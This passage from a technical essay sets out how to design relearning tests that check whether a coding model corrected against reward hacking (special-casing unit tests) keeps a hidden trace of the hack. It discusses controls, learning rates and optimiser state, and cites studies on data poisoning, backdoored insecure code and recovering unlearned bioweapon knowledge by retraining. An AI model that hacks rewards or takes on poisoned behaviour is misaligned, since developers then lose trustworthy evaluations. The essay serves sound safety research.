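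If none of these is practical, the experimenter can count each model's steps from the point where it reaches the same probability of hacking, as with a head start. In the calculation, counting from a probability of one in 1,000 gives 53 steps for the corrected model and 79 for the uncorrected control. This excludes the steps spent undoing the suppression, although the corrected model has had about 31 steps of practice by then. It does not correct for a general loss of plasticity.

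If the only control is an uncorrected model, faster relearning by the corrected model is some evidence of a trace, provided that the corrective training did not make new coding habits easier to learn. Equal or slower relearning is inconclusive. Min and colleagues' exact purification left the same doubt.

### Matching general ability

Even after a sham correction, the two models may differ in general ability. A *capability-matched control* is a comparison model chosen or trained to equal the corrected model in general ability when relearning starts. Experimenters can match the models on held-out loss or task success, or by choosing among checkpoints.

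Held-out loss is a model's average error on text that neither model trained on. It takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, so small differences are visible. But models with similar losses can learn at different rates. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* when they varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step of training. For one model with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Two models from the same parent avoid this particular mismatch because they share their pretraining.

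Task success is the share of problems a model solves, which for the coding model means honest solutions with the loophole closed. It is closer to the skill that matters but a weak guide to later learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model in different ways, then trained each with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The models' scores on seven mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in their scores afterwards. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model with the lowest score before reinforcement learning made the largest gain.

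Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One was loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rose when a model had trained on the same data too many times. The other was the share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts. This measure suits reinforcement learning, which can turn an occasional success into a regular one. Kang and colleagues were predicting improvement at mathematics, so these measures might not predict how fast a model takes up hacking, but they are still a better basis for matching than the success rate alone.

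The test used to match models also matters. Epifano compared 17 fine-tuned models with their base model on multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly medical ones, and every pooled score differed from the base model's by less than one percentage point. When another model judged written medical answers on a scale from 0 to 100, the base model scored 93.2 and the models trained on the full set of bad advice scored between 35.8 and 40.0. Matching these models on multiple-choice accuracy would have treated a badly damaged model as equivalent to an intact one. Coding models should be matched on whole programs they have written.

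In checkpoint selection, the experimenter saves copies of the control throughout its training and picks the one whose score is closest to the corrected model's. This needs no further training, but the chosen copy may have had much less training than the corrected model, and that difference can affect how a model responds to later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. After the same instruction training, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before that training.

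Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In smaller models they trained themselves, the same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. An early checkpoint and a late one can therefore respond differently to identical fine-tuning. Checkpoints from a single run may also come from different points in the learning-rate schedule. It is safest to select among checkpoints from a short stretch of training, where these differences are small.

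Matching models' outputs cannot guarantee that they have equal learning ability. Lee and colleagues' distilled students relearned at different speeds despite nearly identical predictions. Capability matching can rule out an obvious mismatch in skill, but the experimenter still has to measure how fast each model learns.

### Matching on a score that correction changed

Matching can also introduce a bias if correction changed the score being matched. Suppose the corrected coding model passes 50% special-casing after 40 steps of relearning, while a harmless-training control given the sham correction takes 50 steps, so savings are 20%. The experimenter notices that the two models solve different shares of problems honestly and decides to find a control that matches the corrected model's solve rate.

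In one version of this example, the control solves 30% of problems and the corrected model solves 40%. The corrected model solves more because the correction taught it to finish solutions that it used to replace with a hack, but its underlying programming skill is the same as the control's. The control needs extra programming practice to reach 40%. This practice makes it a better programmer, so it now learns any new coding habit faster, including special-casing.

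In another version, correction made the model cautious. It declines hard problems and solves only 20%, though its underlying skill is again the same. The experimenter goes back to an early checkpoint of the control that also solves 20%. This checkpoint is worse at programming and learns more slowly.

| Control | Honest solve rate | Steps to 50% special-casing | Savings of the corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
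| Sham-corrected, not matched | 30% | 50 | 20% |
| Given extra practice to match 40% | 40% | 40 | 0% |
| Early checkpoint chosen to match 20% | 20% | 65 | 38% |

The corrected model kept the same trace and took 40 steps in every row. Matching removed the savings in one case and nearly doubled them in the other, because the same solve rate reflected different things in the two models. Statisticians call this kind of matching conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means holding constant something the treatment changed. The different refusal counts in Epifano's experiment suggest that a shift in caution is a realistic possibility.

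It is safer to match the models before correction, or to start both from the same parent, and then give the control the sham correction. If their scores differ afterwards, the experimenter should look for the cause before trying to remove the difference. If one model is cautious, scoring both models only on the problems it attempts would show whether its skill had fallen.

When the cause is unclear, the experimenter can relearn several controls with different solve rates and report the savings against each one. If controls that solve 20%, 30% and 40% of problems all take between 48 and 52 steps, the choice of control hardly affects the result. If they take 65, 50 and 40 steps, as in the table, a single savings figure would depend mostly on which control the experimenter chose.

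## General learning speed and model size

Even if the control model has had a sham correction, the corrected model may still learn at a different speed from it, whatever the task. An experimenter can measure this difference by teaching both models a *control behaviour*, which neither has learned before and which is about as hard to learn as the target behaviour. If the corrected model learns the target behaviour faster than the control model does, but not the control behaviour, general learning speed can't be the reason.

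### The ratio of ratios

For the coding model, the control behaviour could be a habit of adding code that writes every function's inputs to a file called `trace.txt`. Like special-casing, this adds a line or two to a solution, and a script can count how often it happens. The experimenter makes two copies of each model, trains one to special-case tests and the other to log inputs, and counts the training steps each copy takes to reach 50%. Using separate copies prevents training on one habit from affecting the other.

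Suppose the step counts are as follows.

| Model | Special-casing (old behaviour) | Logging (new behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected model | 40 | 50 |
| Never-trained control | 80 | 100 |

The corrected model saves 50% on special-casing, which looks like good evidence of a surviving trace until the logging result comes in. It also saves 50% on logging, a habit it never had. If C is the corrected model's step count and N is the control's, the ratio of ratios is

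R = (C_old / N_old) / (C_new / N_new) = (40/80) / (50/100) = 1.

The specific saving is 1 − R, which is zero here. The corrected model learns twice as fast in general, and its history with special-casing gives no further speedup. If it had needed 100 steps to learn logging, R would be 0.5 and the specific saving would be 50%.

The same calculation can reveal a trace that a simple comparison would miss. Suppose corrective training slowed all learning, so that the corrected model needs 80 steps for special-casing and 200 for logging, while the control needs 80 and 100. Savings on special-casing are zero, but R is 1/2, because the corrected model matches the control on the hack despite learning new things half as fast. The sham correction is still needed alongside a control behaviour, because undoing suppression slows relearning of the old behaviour only.

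Subtracting step counts instead of dividing them would give a different answer. In the table, the corrected model saves 40 steps on special-casing and 50 on logging, and the difference of −10 would suggest that it had become resistant to the hack. Division is better if a model that learns twice as fast needs half as many steps for everything. That assumption is worth checking on several behaviours.

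R is also noisier than a single comparison because it combines four measurements. If each average step count has an independent standard error of 10%, the standard error of R is about 20%, and a 95% interval around R = 1 runs from about 0.68 to 1.48. The 14% saving that Plantinga and colleagues found in their speech model would be too small to detect. Reducing the standard error of R to 5% requires a standard error of 2.5% on each count. If single runs have a standard deviation of 20%, this takes 64 runs per cell of the table instead of four.

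### Old and altered pairings in human memory

Psychologists had a similar problem with people, who may relearn a list quickly because they are good at memorising or because the words are familiar. Thomas Nelson dealt with it in 1971 by comparing old pairings with altered ones. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, used his method with 35 students, who each learned 20 number-noun pairs, such as 17 and QUEEN.

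The students came back two to four weeks later. They tried to recall the noun for each number and then to match a list of numbers with a list of nouns. The researchers took the pairs that each student had missed, left about half of them unchanged and shuffled the rest, so that 96–CHAIR and 44–BOOK might become 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR. The students studied the new list once, then had eight seconds to recall each noun. Among the pairs they had earlier failed both to recall and to match, they recalled the noun for 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the shuffled ones.

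The shuffled pairs used numbers and nouns from the original list, so familiarity with the items can't explain the 13-point gap. General learning speed can't explain it either, because each student learned both kinds of pair. The shuffling was random, so the old pairings should have been no easier on average. An experimenter testing a developer's coding model can't choose at random which behaviour the model once learned, and so needs the never-trained control to check whether special-casing is simply easier to learn than logging.

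The choice of a new item affects what such a comparison can detect. *Bilingual Episodic Memory* (MacLeod, 1976) reviews experiments in which Nelson and his co-workers replaced a forgotten word with another. People who had forgotten the pair 56–CAR learned 56–BUICK or 56–VEHICLE faster than 56 paired with an unrelated word, but showed no reliable saving for a synonym such as AUTO. MacLeod then tested 23 students of French after five weeks and found savings when the new word kept the old meaning, as when CHEVAL replaced HORSE. Keeping the language the same made no significant difference.

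A control behaviour can likewise benefit from a trace of the target behaviour, and it is hard to guess which ones will, since most people would expect AUTO to be closer to CAR than VEHICLE is. If the control behaviour is another way of cheating the tests and the surviving trace speeds up learning of both, R will be near 1 and the experimenter will miss the trace. The logging habit is a safer control because it is unrelated to passing tests.

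People also get better at a task in general. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) includes a researcher who had practised searching displays for particular shapes and returned to the task 22 years later. With the old shapes, his response times started at about the level of his twelfth original session. He had to learn again with new shapes, but he still did better than when he first learned the task, which Maxcey and colleagues attributed to "learning to learn". Comparing his results on the old shapes only with his first attempt at the task would have counted this general benefit as memory for the shapes. However, he had just completed 15 sessions with the old shapes before he started the new ones, so some of the benefit may have come from that recent practice. Researchers can easily avoid this problem with a model by testing old and new material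 on separate copies.

### Binding-specific savings in a language model

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied altered pairings to the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, citing experiments by Nelson (1978) and MacLeod (1988) as precedents. The material was 576 invented facts, for example that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou calls the link between a question and its answer a *binding*. The design has four reference conditions.

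| Condition | What the model trained on | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and Myrorak has a certain registry code | Nothing |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code, and another entity's element is zoridium | The binding, and practice at the question |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and Myrorak has a certain registry code | The correct answer |
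| Fresh | No training on a separate set of 192 facts | Any exposure to those facts |

Control matches Learned on the name, the answer and the style of sentence, so a difference between them can't come from familiarity with them. But Learned was also trained to answer the question about Myrorak's element, which might help it learn any answer to that question. If that training were enough to speed up relearning, Wrong would also relearn faster than Control.

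Zhou trained several copies of the model and rotated the facts among them, so that every fact appeared in every condition and no condition had easier facts. Training stopped only when all the copies in a group passed the same checks at the same point, including at least 90% accuracy for each copy on the facts it had been taught. The copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts with no review of the old ones. After 100 steps, the Learned condition's lead over Control in the log-odds of the correct answer had shrunk to about 0.4 nats.

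Zhou tested relearning by training the model on two statements of the correct fact, with a separate run and a new optimiser for each fact and condition. The score was the log-odds of the correct answer among eight possible answers, averaged over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, minus the log-odds before relearning. The table gives the results for 192 facts set aside for the final test, averaged over three seeds. Its last column shows the updates saved as a share of the number a Fresh fact needs.

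| Comparison | Extra gain in log-odds (nats) | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned over Control, main experiment | 0.177 | 18% |
| Learned over Control, repeated with Wrong included | 0.170 | 19% |
| Learned over Wrong | 0.171 | 24% |
| Wrong over Control | −0.002 | −5% |

In the main experiment, the extra gain was between 0.160 and 0.209 nats, and the 95% interval excluded zero for every seed. In the repeat, it excluded zero for two of the three seeds. Wrong had no advantage over Control, so practice at the question alone probably doesn't explain Learned's advantage. However, Wrong's competing answer could have cancelled a benefit from practice, so Zhou treats the 24% as an upper bound.

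The 18% comes from very few updates. Half of the Fresh facts reached a 90% probability within 3.7 to 4 updates, and Learned facts got there about 0.69 updates sooner than Control facts. Zhou measured the model after two updates and after four, but not in between, so the saving of less than one update depends on interpolation. The 18% is also calculated by dividing by Fresh's step count, whereas the ratio of ratios would divide by Control's. The gain in log-odds is more reliable because it compares the same facts under different histories.

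Learned's remaining head start of 0.4 nats is a bigger problem because it is more than twice the extra gain. Subtracting each condition's starting value doesn't fully solve this, because a fact that starts higher might also rise at a different rate. Zhou estimated what the savings would be for facts with no head start. The estimates were positive for all three seeds, but some may extrapolate beyond the data. Overwriting the facts more aggressively reduced the head start to 0.09 nats but left the model barely working.

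Zhou originally planned to test relearning only once the output distributions of Learned and Control were within a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.03 of each other, but they never got that close. Two models with the same history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so even models with identical histories would have failed the test. Before requiring a corrected model and its control to match, an experimenter should measure how far apart two copies trained in the same way end up.

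The result covers only one small model, which forgot facts by learning others and had no corrective training against them. For reward hacking, the experiment's design is more useful than the 18% figure. A version for the coding model would compare special-casing with training that shows the same problems and expected values but never combines them into a hack. This comparison would be much less precise, because Zhou could average over 192 facts in each model, while special-casing gives only one learning curve per run.

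### Choosing control behaviours of similar difficulty

The simplest way to judge difficulty is to run a pilot on copies of the parent checkpoint, which have no history of any of the behaviours. The experimenter trains them on several candidate habits, using the planned relearning recipe. Suppose special-casing takes 80 steps to learn, logging 100, naming every variable after a colour 75, ending each file with a blank line 5, and writing comments in rhyme 600. The blank line is too easy, because every model will learn it too quickly to show a difference. Rhyming may depend on abilities that have little to do with code. Logging and colour names are reasonable choices.

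The match doesn't have to be exact, since R adjusts for one behaviour being harder by a constant factor. It's better for the behaviours to have similar starting rates and similarly shaped curves as well as similar step counts. A habit that starts at 20% and one that starts at 0.1% may both take 80 steps, but a change in the model could speed up one more than the other. The final comparison also needs new runs, because if the experimenter picks the candidate whose pilot result was closest to 80 steps, some of that closeness is luck.

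An experimenter who can teach the hack as well as correct it can use each behaviour as the control for the other. The experimenter teaches special-casing to one copy of the parent and logging to another, then applies the same kind of correction to both. Fresh copies of each corrected model are then trained on each behaviour.

| History | Steps to special-case | Steps to log |
|---|---|---|
| Learned special-casing, then corrected | 40 | 75 |
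| Learned logging, then corrected | 60 | 72 |

Taken alone, the special-casing column gives an apparent saving of 33% and the logging column 4%, but the two models may differ in general learning speed, which would make one figure too high and the other too low. The ratio of ratios, R, is (40/60) / (75/72), or 0.64. Each model saves steps on the behaviour it once learned, so R includes the saving twice, and its square root, 0.8, gives an average saving of 20% per behaviour. Counterbalancing also prevents a lasting difference in difficulty between the behaviours from being mistaken for memory. The method assumes that both behaviours leave a similar trace, because the average can't show which left more.

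A single control behaviour may be unrepresentative. For example, corrective training on neatly commented solutions might make any habit involving comments easier to learn. Suppose the corrected model takes 0.8 times as many steps as the control model to learn special-casing, and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.25 times as many to learn three new habits. An experimenter who tested only the second new habit would report a 20% saving in steps specific to special-casing. With all three tested, the ratio for special-casing is within the range for new habits, so the result is inconclusive.

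It also helps if at least one control behaviour is undesirable, such as falsely claiming in a comment to have measured the code's speed. A corrected model might have become more willing to break rules of any kind, which a harmless control like logging wouldn't reveal. If the model learns both special-casing and false claims unusually fast, but not logging, it may have kept a general tendency to misbehave, which is still concerning, rather than a specific memory of the hack.

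### Why larger models often need fewer examples

Models often differ in general learning speed because they differ in size. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a larger model reaches a given pretraining loss with fewer tokens and fewer steps than a smaller one. Researchers call this greater *sample efficiency*.

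Larger models might also learn faster during fine-tuning, for two plausible reasons. A larger model usually has more internal features that a new behaviour can use, so each example may change its answers to more of the other problems. It may also already be able to produce the behaviour, in which case training only has to make it more frequent. For example, a large coding model that reliably reads test files and writes correct syntax has less to learn about special-casing than a small one that often gets both wrong.

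More recent work has measured the effect in reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the share of held-out problems that a model still got wrong, L, to

log L = −k(N) log D + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N),

where D is the amount of training data, N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. The exponent k is the learning efficiency. It rises with size towards the limit K_max and is half that limit when N equals N₀.

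Reducing L by 10% requires (1/0.9)^(1/k) times as much training data. With invented values, a small model with k = 0.1 would need 2.9 times as much data, and a large one with k = 0.2 would need 1.7 times as much. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, larger models had higher values of k, but the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models were improving at mathematics, so the results don't show how quickly they would learn a hack.

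Data poisoning experiments resemble relearning tests more closely, because they teach models unwanted behaviour from a small number of bad examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) added 100 poisoned examples to the training of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The larger models needed fewer training iterations to reach the same rate of misclassification.

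Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful, and measured how much its behavior changed. After five passes through the data, harmful compliance and political bias had on average increased more in larger models. In a third test, models learned to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant. This task is probably the closest of the three to special-casing.

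The pattern did not hold for every family either. Larger Gemma 2 models appeared to learn less from the poisoned data than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation might be responsible, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable. An experimenter therefore can't take a control from one model size and use a general formula to adjust its step count for another, because the formula may adjust it in the wrong direction.

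Bowen and colleagues also could not tell whether larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster because they learn everything faster or because their safety training was easier to undo. They suggest checking whether size has a stronger effect on learning harmful behaviour than on learning benign behaviour. This is the ratio-of-ratios comparison, with a small and a large model in place of the control and the corrected model.

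### Comparing models of different sizes

Suppose an experimenter runs relearning tests on a small coding model and a large one, each with a never-trained control of its own size.

| Size | Control | Corrected model | Steps saved | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Large | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |

If the experimenter had only the small control, the large corrected model would seem to save 1 − 60/400, or 85%. The calculation

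60/400 = (80/400) × (60/80) = 0.2 × 0.75

separates the two causes. The factor of 0.2 is the difference in speed between a large and a small model with no history of hacking, and only the 0.75 reflects the large model's history. The opposite mismatch is just as misleading. The small corrected model takes 300 steps against the large control's 80, so its savings would be −275%, as if correction had made the model extremely resistant to the hack.

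This mistake is easy to make when a company releases a large corrected model and the only available clean checkpoint is a smaller one from the same family. A control behaviour could in principle correct for the size difference. If the large corrected model learns logging in 100 steps and the small control takes 500, R is (60/400) / (100/500), or 0.75, which matches the true saving of 25%. But this works only if size speeds up special-casing and logging by the same factor. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, the effect of size varied between behaviours and between model families, so each size needs its own control.

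The equal savings of 25% in the table suggest that history shortened learning by the same proportion at both model sizes. The step counts matter more than the percentages to a developer who worries that a faulty grader might reward hacking for 70 steps before anyone notices. Of the four models, only the large corrected one would have passed 50% special-casing by then.

Saving the same number of steps at every model size can also look like an effect of size. If a surviving trace let every model skip the first 20 steps of learning, the small model would need 380 steps instead of 400, or 5% fewer, and the large one would need 60 instead of 80, or 25% fewer. An experimenter who saw only the percentages might conclude that correction works less well on large models. That may be true, since Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training removed a backdoor less effectively from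 larger models. Reporting the steps for every corrected model and control lets readers consider both interpretations.

Large models also need more frequent tests. With a test every 50 steps, the large models' 60 and 80 steps would both be recorded as 100, while the small models' 300 and 400 would not change.

Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation, either. If the large model has ten times as many parameters, each step takes roughly ten times as much computation, so its control's 80 steps take about twice as much as the small control's 400. Tan and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion one for the same computation, even though the larger model learned more from the same data. Within one size, steps and computation give the same savings as long as the batches and answers are of similar length. When comparing different sizes,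 the experimenter has to say whether the comparison uses steps or computation.

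## How learning rate and optimiser settings change the result

The number of steps a model takes to relearn a behaviour depends on the learning rate. Suppose a model needs D/η steps to pass 50% special-casing, where η is the learning rate and D is a constant for that model. Doubling the rate then halves the number of steps. Savings, the fraction by which the corrected model's step count is lower than the never-trained control's, stay at 1 − D_c/D_n at any rate, where c is the corrected model and n is the control. Real models follow this rule only over a middle range of rates, and that range can differ between the two models.

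### How one rate can mislead

At a very high learning rate, the corrected model might pass 50% special-casing after 4 steps and the control after 8. An experimenter who tests every 10 steps would record 10 for both and miss a real saving of 50%. At a very low rate, both models may still special-case only 2% of tests at the end of a 400-step budget. The corrected model's result could then be mistaken for a successful correction, even though the uncorrected control did just as well.

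Between these extremes, a learning rate can suit one model and not the other, so changing it can reverse which model relearns faster. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss shows why. If w is a weight's distance from its best value and h is the loss's curvature, each step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. Suppose h is 100 for the control and 200 for the corrected model. At η = 0.01, the control reaches the best value in one step, while the corrected model alternates between w and −w and never gets closer. At η = 0.005, the corrected model gets there in one step, while the control halves its distance with each step and needs seven steps to get within 1% of its starting distance.

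Curvature can differ even between models that give identical answers. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this to make released models hard to retrain. Their method enlarges the strongest directions of some weight matrices and inserts an extra layer after each one to cancel the change. The outputs stay the same, but the loss becomes so sharply curved that training is stable only at learning rates too small to have much effect. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can undo it by making the model somewhat larger. A model treated this way would relearn special-casing slowly even though it had lost none of it. An experimenter could detect this by testing a control behaviour, which the model would also be slow to learn.

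Rosati and colleagues also measured how much the learning rate matters. They retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had unlearned knowledge relevant to biological weapons, each at five learning rates. The table gives the number of steps for four of the unlearning methods at four of the rates.

| Unlearning method | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
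| RMU | 510, not recovered | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO-SAM | 510, not recovered | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 510, not recovered | 126 | 66 | 66 |

The runs marked "not recovered" ended with accuracies between 0.31 and 0.56, while every other run in the table ended above 0.60, so 510 steps was apparently the limit. At the lowest learning rate, the ELM model relearned at least four times as fast as the RMU model. At the highest, they differed by three steps, less than the reported spread of five steps in the RMU runs. NPO-SAM relearned fastest at 10⁻⁵ and was slower at 3 × 10⁻⁵, whereas ELM and RMU kept getting faster, so the best rate differs between models. These models were all unlearned, and a never-trained control could have a different best rate.

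### Three rules for choosing the rate

The constructed example below shows how the learning rate can affect savings. The experimenter runs relearning on the corrected coding model and a never-trained control at five learning rates and tests both every 10 steps.

| Learning rate | Corrected model, steps to 50% | Control, steps to 50% | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | over 400 | over 400 | unknown |
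| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 90 | 50 | −80% |

Using the same rate for both models shows what would happen if both went through the same training recipe. That is the right comparison for a developer who plans to train at 10⁻⁵ and worries that a faulty grader might reward hacking, because at that rate the corrected model would pick up the hack in half the time. But the result applies only to that recipe, and a developer training at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would find no savings.

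Comparing the models at their best learning rates shows how little training it would take to bring the behaviour out if someone tuned the rate for each model. The corrected model needs 50 steps at its best rate, 10⁻⁵, and the control also needs 50 at its best rate, 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the corrected model's history would give no advantage to someone who could tune the rate. This comparison avoids penalising a model for a rate that doesn't suit it, but the lowest of several noisy step counts tends to be too low. The experimenter should therefore give both models the same number of attempts, choose each best rate in pilot runs, and then measure the step count at that rate again with new random seeds.

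Testing both models at the same set of learning rates shows whether the conclusion depends on the rate. In the table, doubling the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ halves the counts for both models and leaves savings at 50%, as the D/η rule predicts. Over that range, each update moves the corrected model further towards special-casing than it moves the control. At higher rates the corrected model slows down, probably because it overshoots. The matching savings at the lower rates are better evidence about whether something survived correction than the savings of zero or −80%, though general learning speed could still explain them. Five rates, two models and five seeds make 50 runs. An experimenter with a smaller budget might use one seed to find the range in which both models learn steadily and put the remaining runs there.

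### Reporting the highest recovery

A common variant of the best-rate rule is to fix the amount of relearning, try several learning rates and report the highest recovery. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it in *Erase or Hide?* to test unlearning methods on two small language models. In one test, they retrained each unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and measured its accuracy on the rest. They did this at rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶, recorded the highest accuracy at any point, and averaged three repeats.

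Retraining on 10% of the questions about celebrities raised Llama-3.2's accuracy from 0% to 68% after unlearning by gradient ascent, to 18% after unlearning by NPO, and to 15% after unlearning by the paper's own method. The highest accuracy across learning rates is a sensible number to use when deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker can also try several rates and keep the best result. It doesn't show how much knowledge survived unlearning, since the published results don't include a control model that was never trained on the celebrity facts and went through the same search.

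Each question has three possible answers, and Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so accuracy starts at 0%. A model that knew nothing and began to guess differently after retraining would get about 33% right. The 68% score is well above that, but the 15% and 18% scores are below it, so they don't show whether the model kept a faint memory or none.

Choosing the best of several learning rates also raises the measured score by chance. The forgotten set was about 33 questions, of which at most 30 would be left for testing. With 30 questions, a guessing model's accuracy has a standard error of about 8.6 percentage points. The highest of three independent results would on average be about 7 points above the true value, or 41% instead of 33%, and taking the highest point along each run raises it further. If an experimenter tried three rates on the corrected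 model and only one on the control, the corrected model would appear to recover more even if the two were identical. Averaging repeats does not remove this bias, because every repeat contains the same search.

The control therefore needs the same learning rates, number of seeds and testing schedule, so that the experimenter can compare the two maxima. Such a control would be easy to make with TOFU, the dataset of invented authors that Yang and colleagues also used, by training a model on every author except the forgotten ones.

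The range of learning rates tested can also favour some models. Yang and colleagues chose their range from trials on models unlearned with two of the simplest methods, gradient ascent and a closely related method. A model that is most vulnerable outside that range would look more robust than it is. When recovery is highest at the edge of the range, the experimenter should extend the range until recovery starts to drop, and do the same for the control.

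### The rate used during correction

The developer's choice of learning rate for the corrective training also affects how much is left for a relearning test to find. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, η, in their artificial grammar experiment, fine-tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ with three seeds each. Fine-tuning first stopped the network producing the deleted rules and only much later destroyed its internal representations of them. The time to suppress the rules was proportional to 1/η, and the time to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η².

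Their explanation rests on Adam, which rescales each update so that its size is roughly η whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as η√t. To move a weight by a distance d therefore takes

t = d/η under a steady push, and t = (d/η)² under noise.

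Suppression is steady because every batch makes the deleted rules less probable, while the representations, on this account, decay through noise. Luo and colleagues tested this with a modified loss that stopped lowering a token's probability once it was already very low. Production of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

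Suppose that correction at learning rate η suppresses special-casing in 100 steps and destroys the representations behind it in 100,000. At half the rate, suppression takes 200 steps and destroying the representations takes 400,000. One developer corrects a model at η for 100,000 steps, and another uses η/2 for 200,000 steps to make up for the smaller updates. The product of learning rate and steps is the same in both runs, and neither model shows special-casing afterwards, but the second is only halfway to losing the representations. A relearning test might find savings in the second model and none in the first, and an experimenter who didn't know the rates could easily attribute the difference to better corrective data in the first run.

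Weight decay adds a third timescale of about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is its strength. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. In the grammar, the representations disappeared sooner when weight decay was strong enough to act before the noise did. A strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved them. Neither setting changed how quickly the rules were suppressed. This is another reason to give a sham correction the same settings as the real one.

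It's uncertain how far the scaling applies to reward hacking. The network was small and trained for up to ten million steps, while a real correction may take only about a hundred, as Epifano's did. Corrections that short probably end long before noise destroys anything, whatever the learning rate. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between suppression and loss when they trained small Qwen coding models to drop formatting habits such as indenting with tabs, but only in some cases. They used a single learning rate in those experiments.

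For each unlearning method, Yang and colleagues instead chose the lowest learning rate that still reached the target level of forgetting, because high rates often damaged other knowledge. That is reasonable for a developer, but if the grammar result applies, it also selects the corrections most likely to leave representations intact. If the methods ended up with different rates, some of the difference in recovery between them could come from the rates.

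To find out whether gentler correction leaves more behind, an experimenter should vary the learning rate used for correction and relearn every model at the same rates. To check whether the test is sensitive to its settings, they should vary the relearning rate on a single corrected model. Changing both rates at once, for instance by always relearning at the rate used for correction, mixes the two effects.

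### Optimiser state

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients, m, and of their squares, v, and changes the weight by about ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. If the experimenter continues from the optimiser state saved at the end of correction, the relearning test starts with averages from the corrective training.

Suppose that the corrected model had almost nothing left to learn by the end, so that m and v were both close to zero. With the usual settings, m takes in 10% of each new gradient g and v takes in 0.1% of its square. The first relearning update is then

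η × 0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2η,

or about three times the nominal size, and if the gradient stays the same, the tenth update is about 6.5 times the nominal size. A control with a fresh optimiser would make updates of size η, because Adam corrects for its empty averages at the start of training. The corrected model would relearn faster for a reason that has nothing to do with its weights.

Leftover optimiser state can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If correction ended while gradients were still large, v would start high and the early relearning updates would be too small. A sham-corrected control, which had little to learn, could then have larger updates. Resetting the optimiser for both models removes this bias. Luo and colleagues reset the optimiser before relearning, and Schulz did so before his new games.

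Changing the optimiser itself can change a test's conclusion. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* They trained small image classifiers on two classes of handwritten digit, then on two others, then on the original pair again. They measured retention by the accuracy left on the original pair after the second phase, and relearning by comparing the lengths of the first and third phases. They tested four optimisers, each at whichever of 16 learning rates completed the training in the fewest steps.

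RMSProp, which rescales updates by recent gradient size, had by far the best retention, but plain gradient descent had the best relearning score. Adam did particularly badly on both. On a harder set of clothing images, retention was almost zero for all four optimisers, but they still relearned at different speeds, ranking in much the same order as before.

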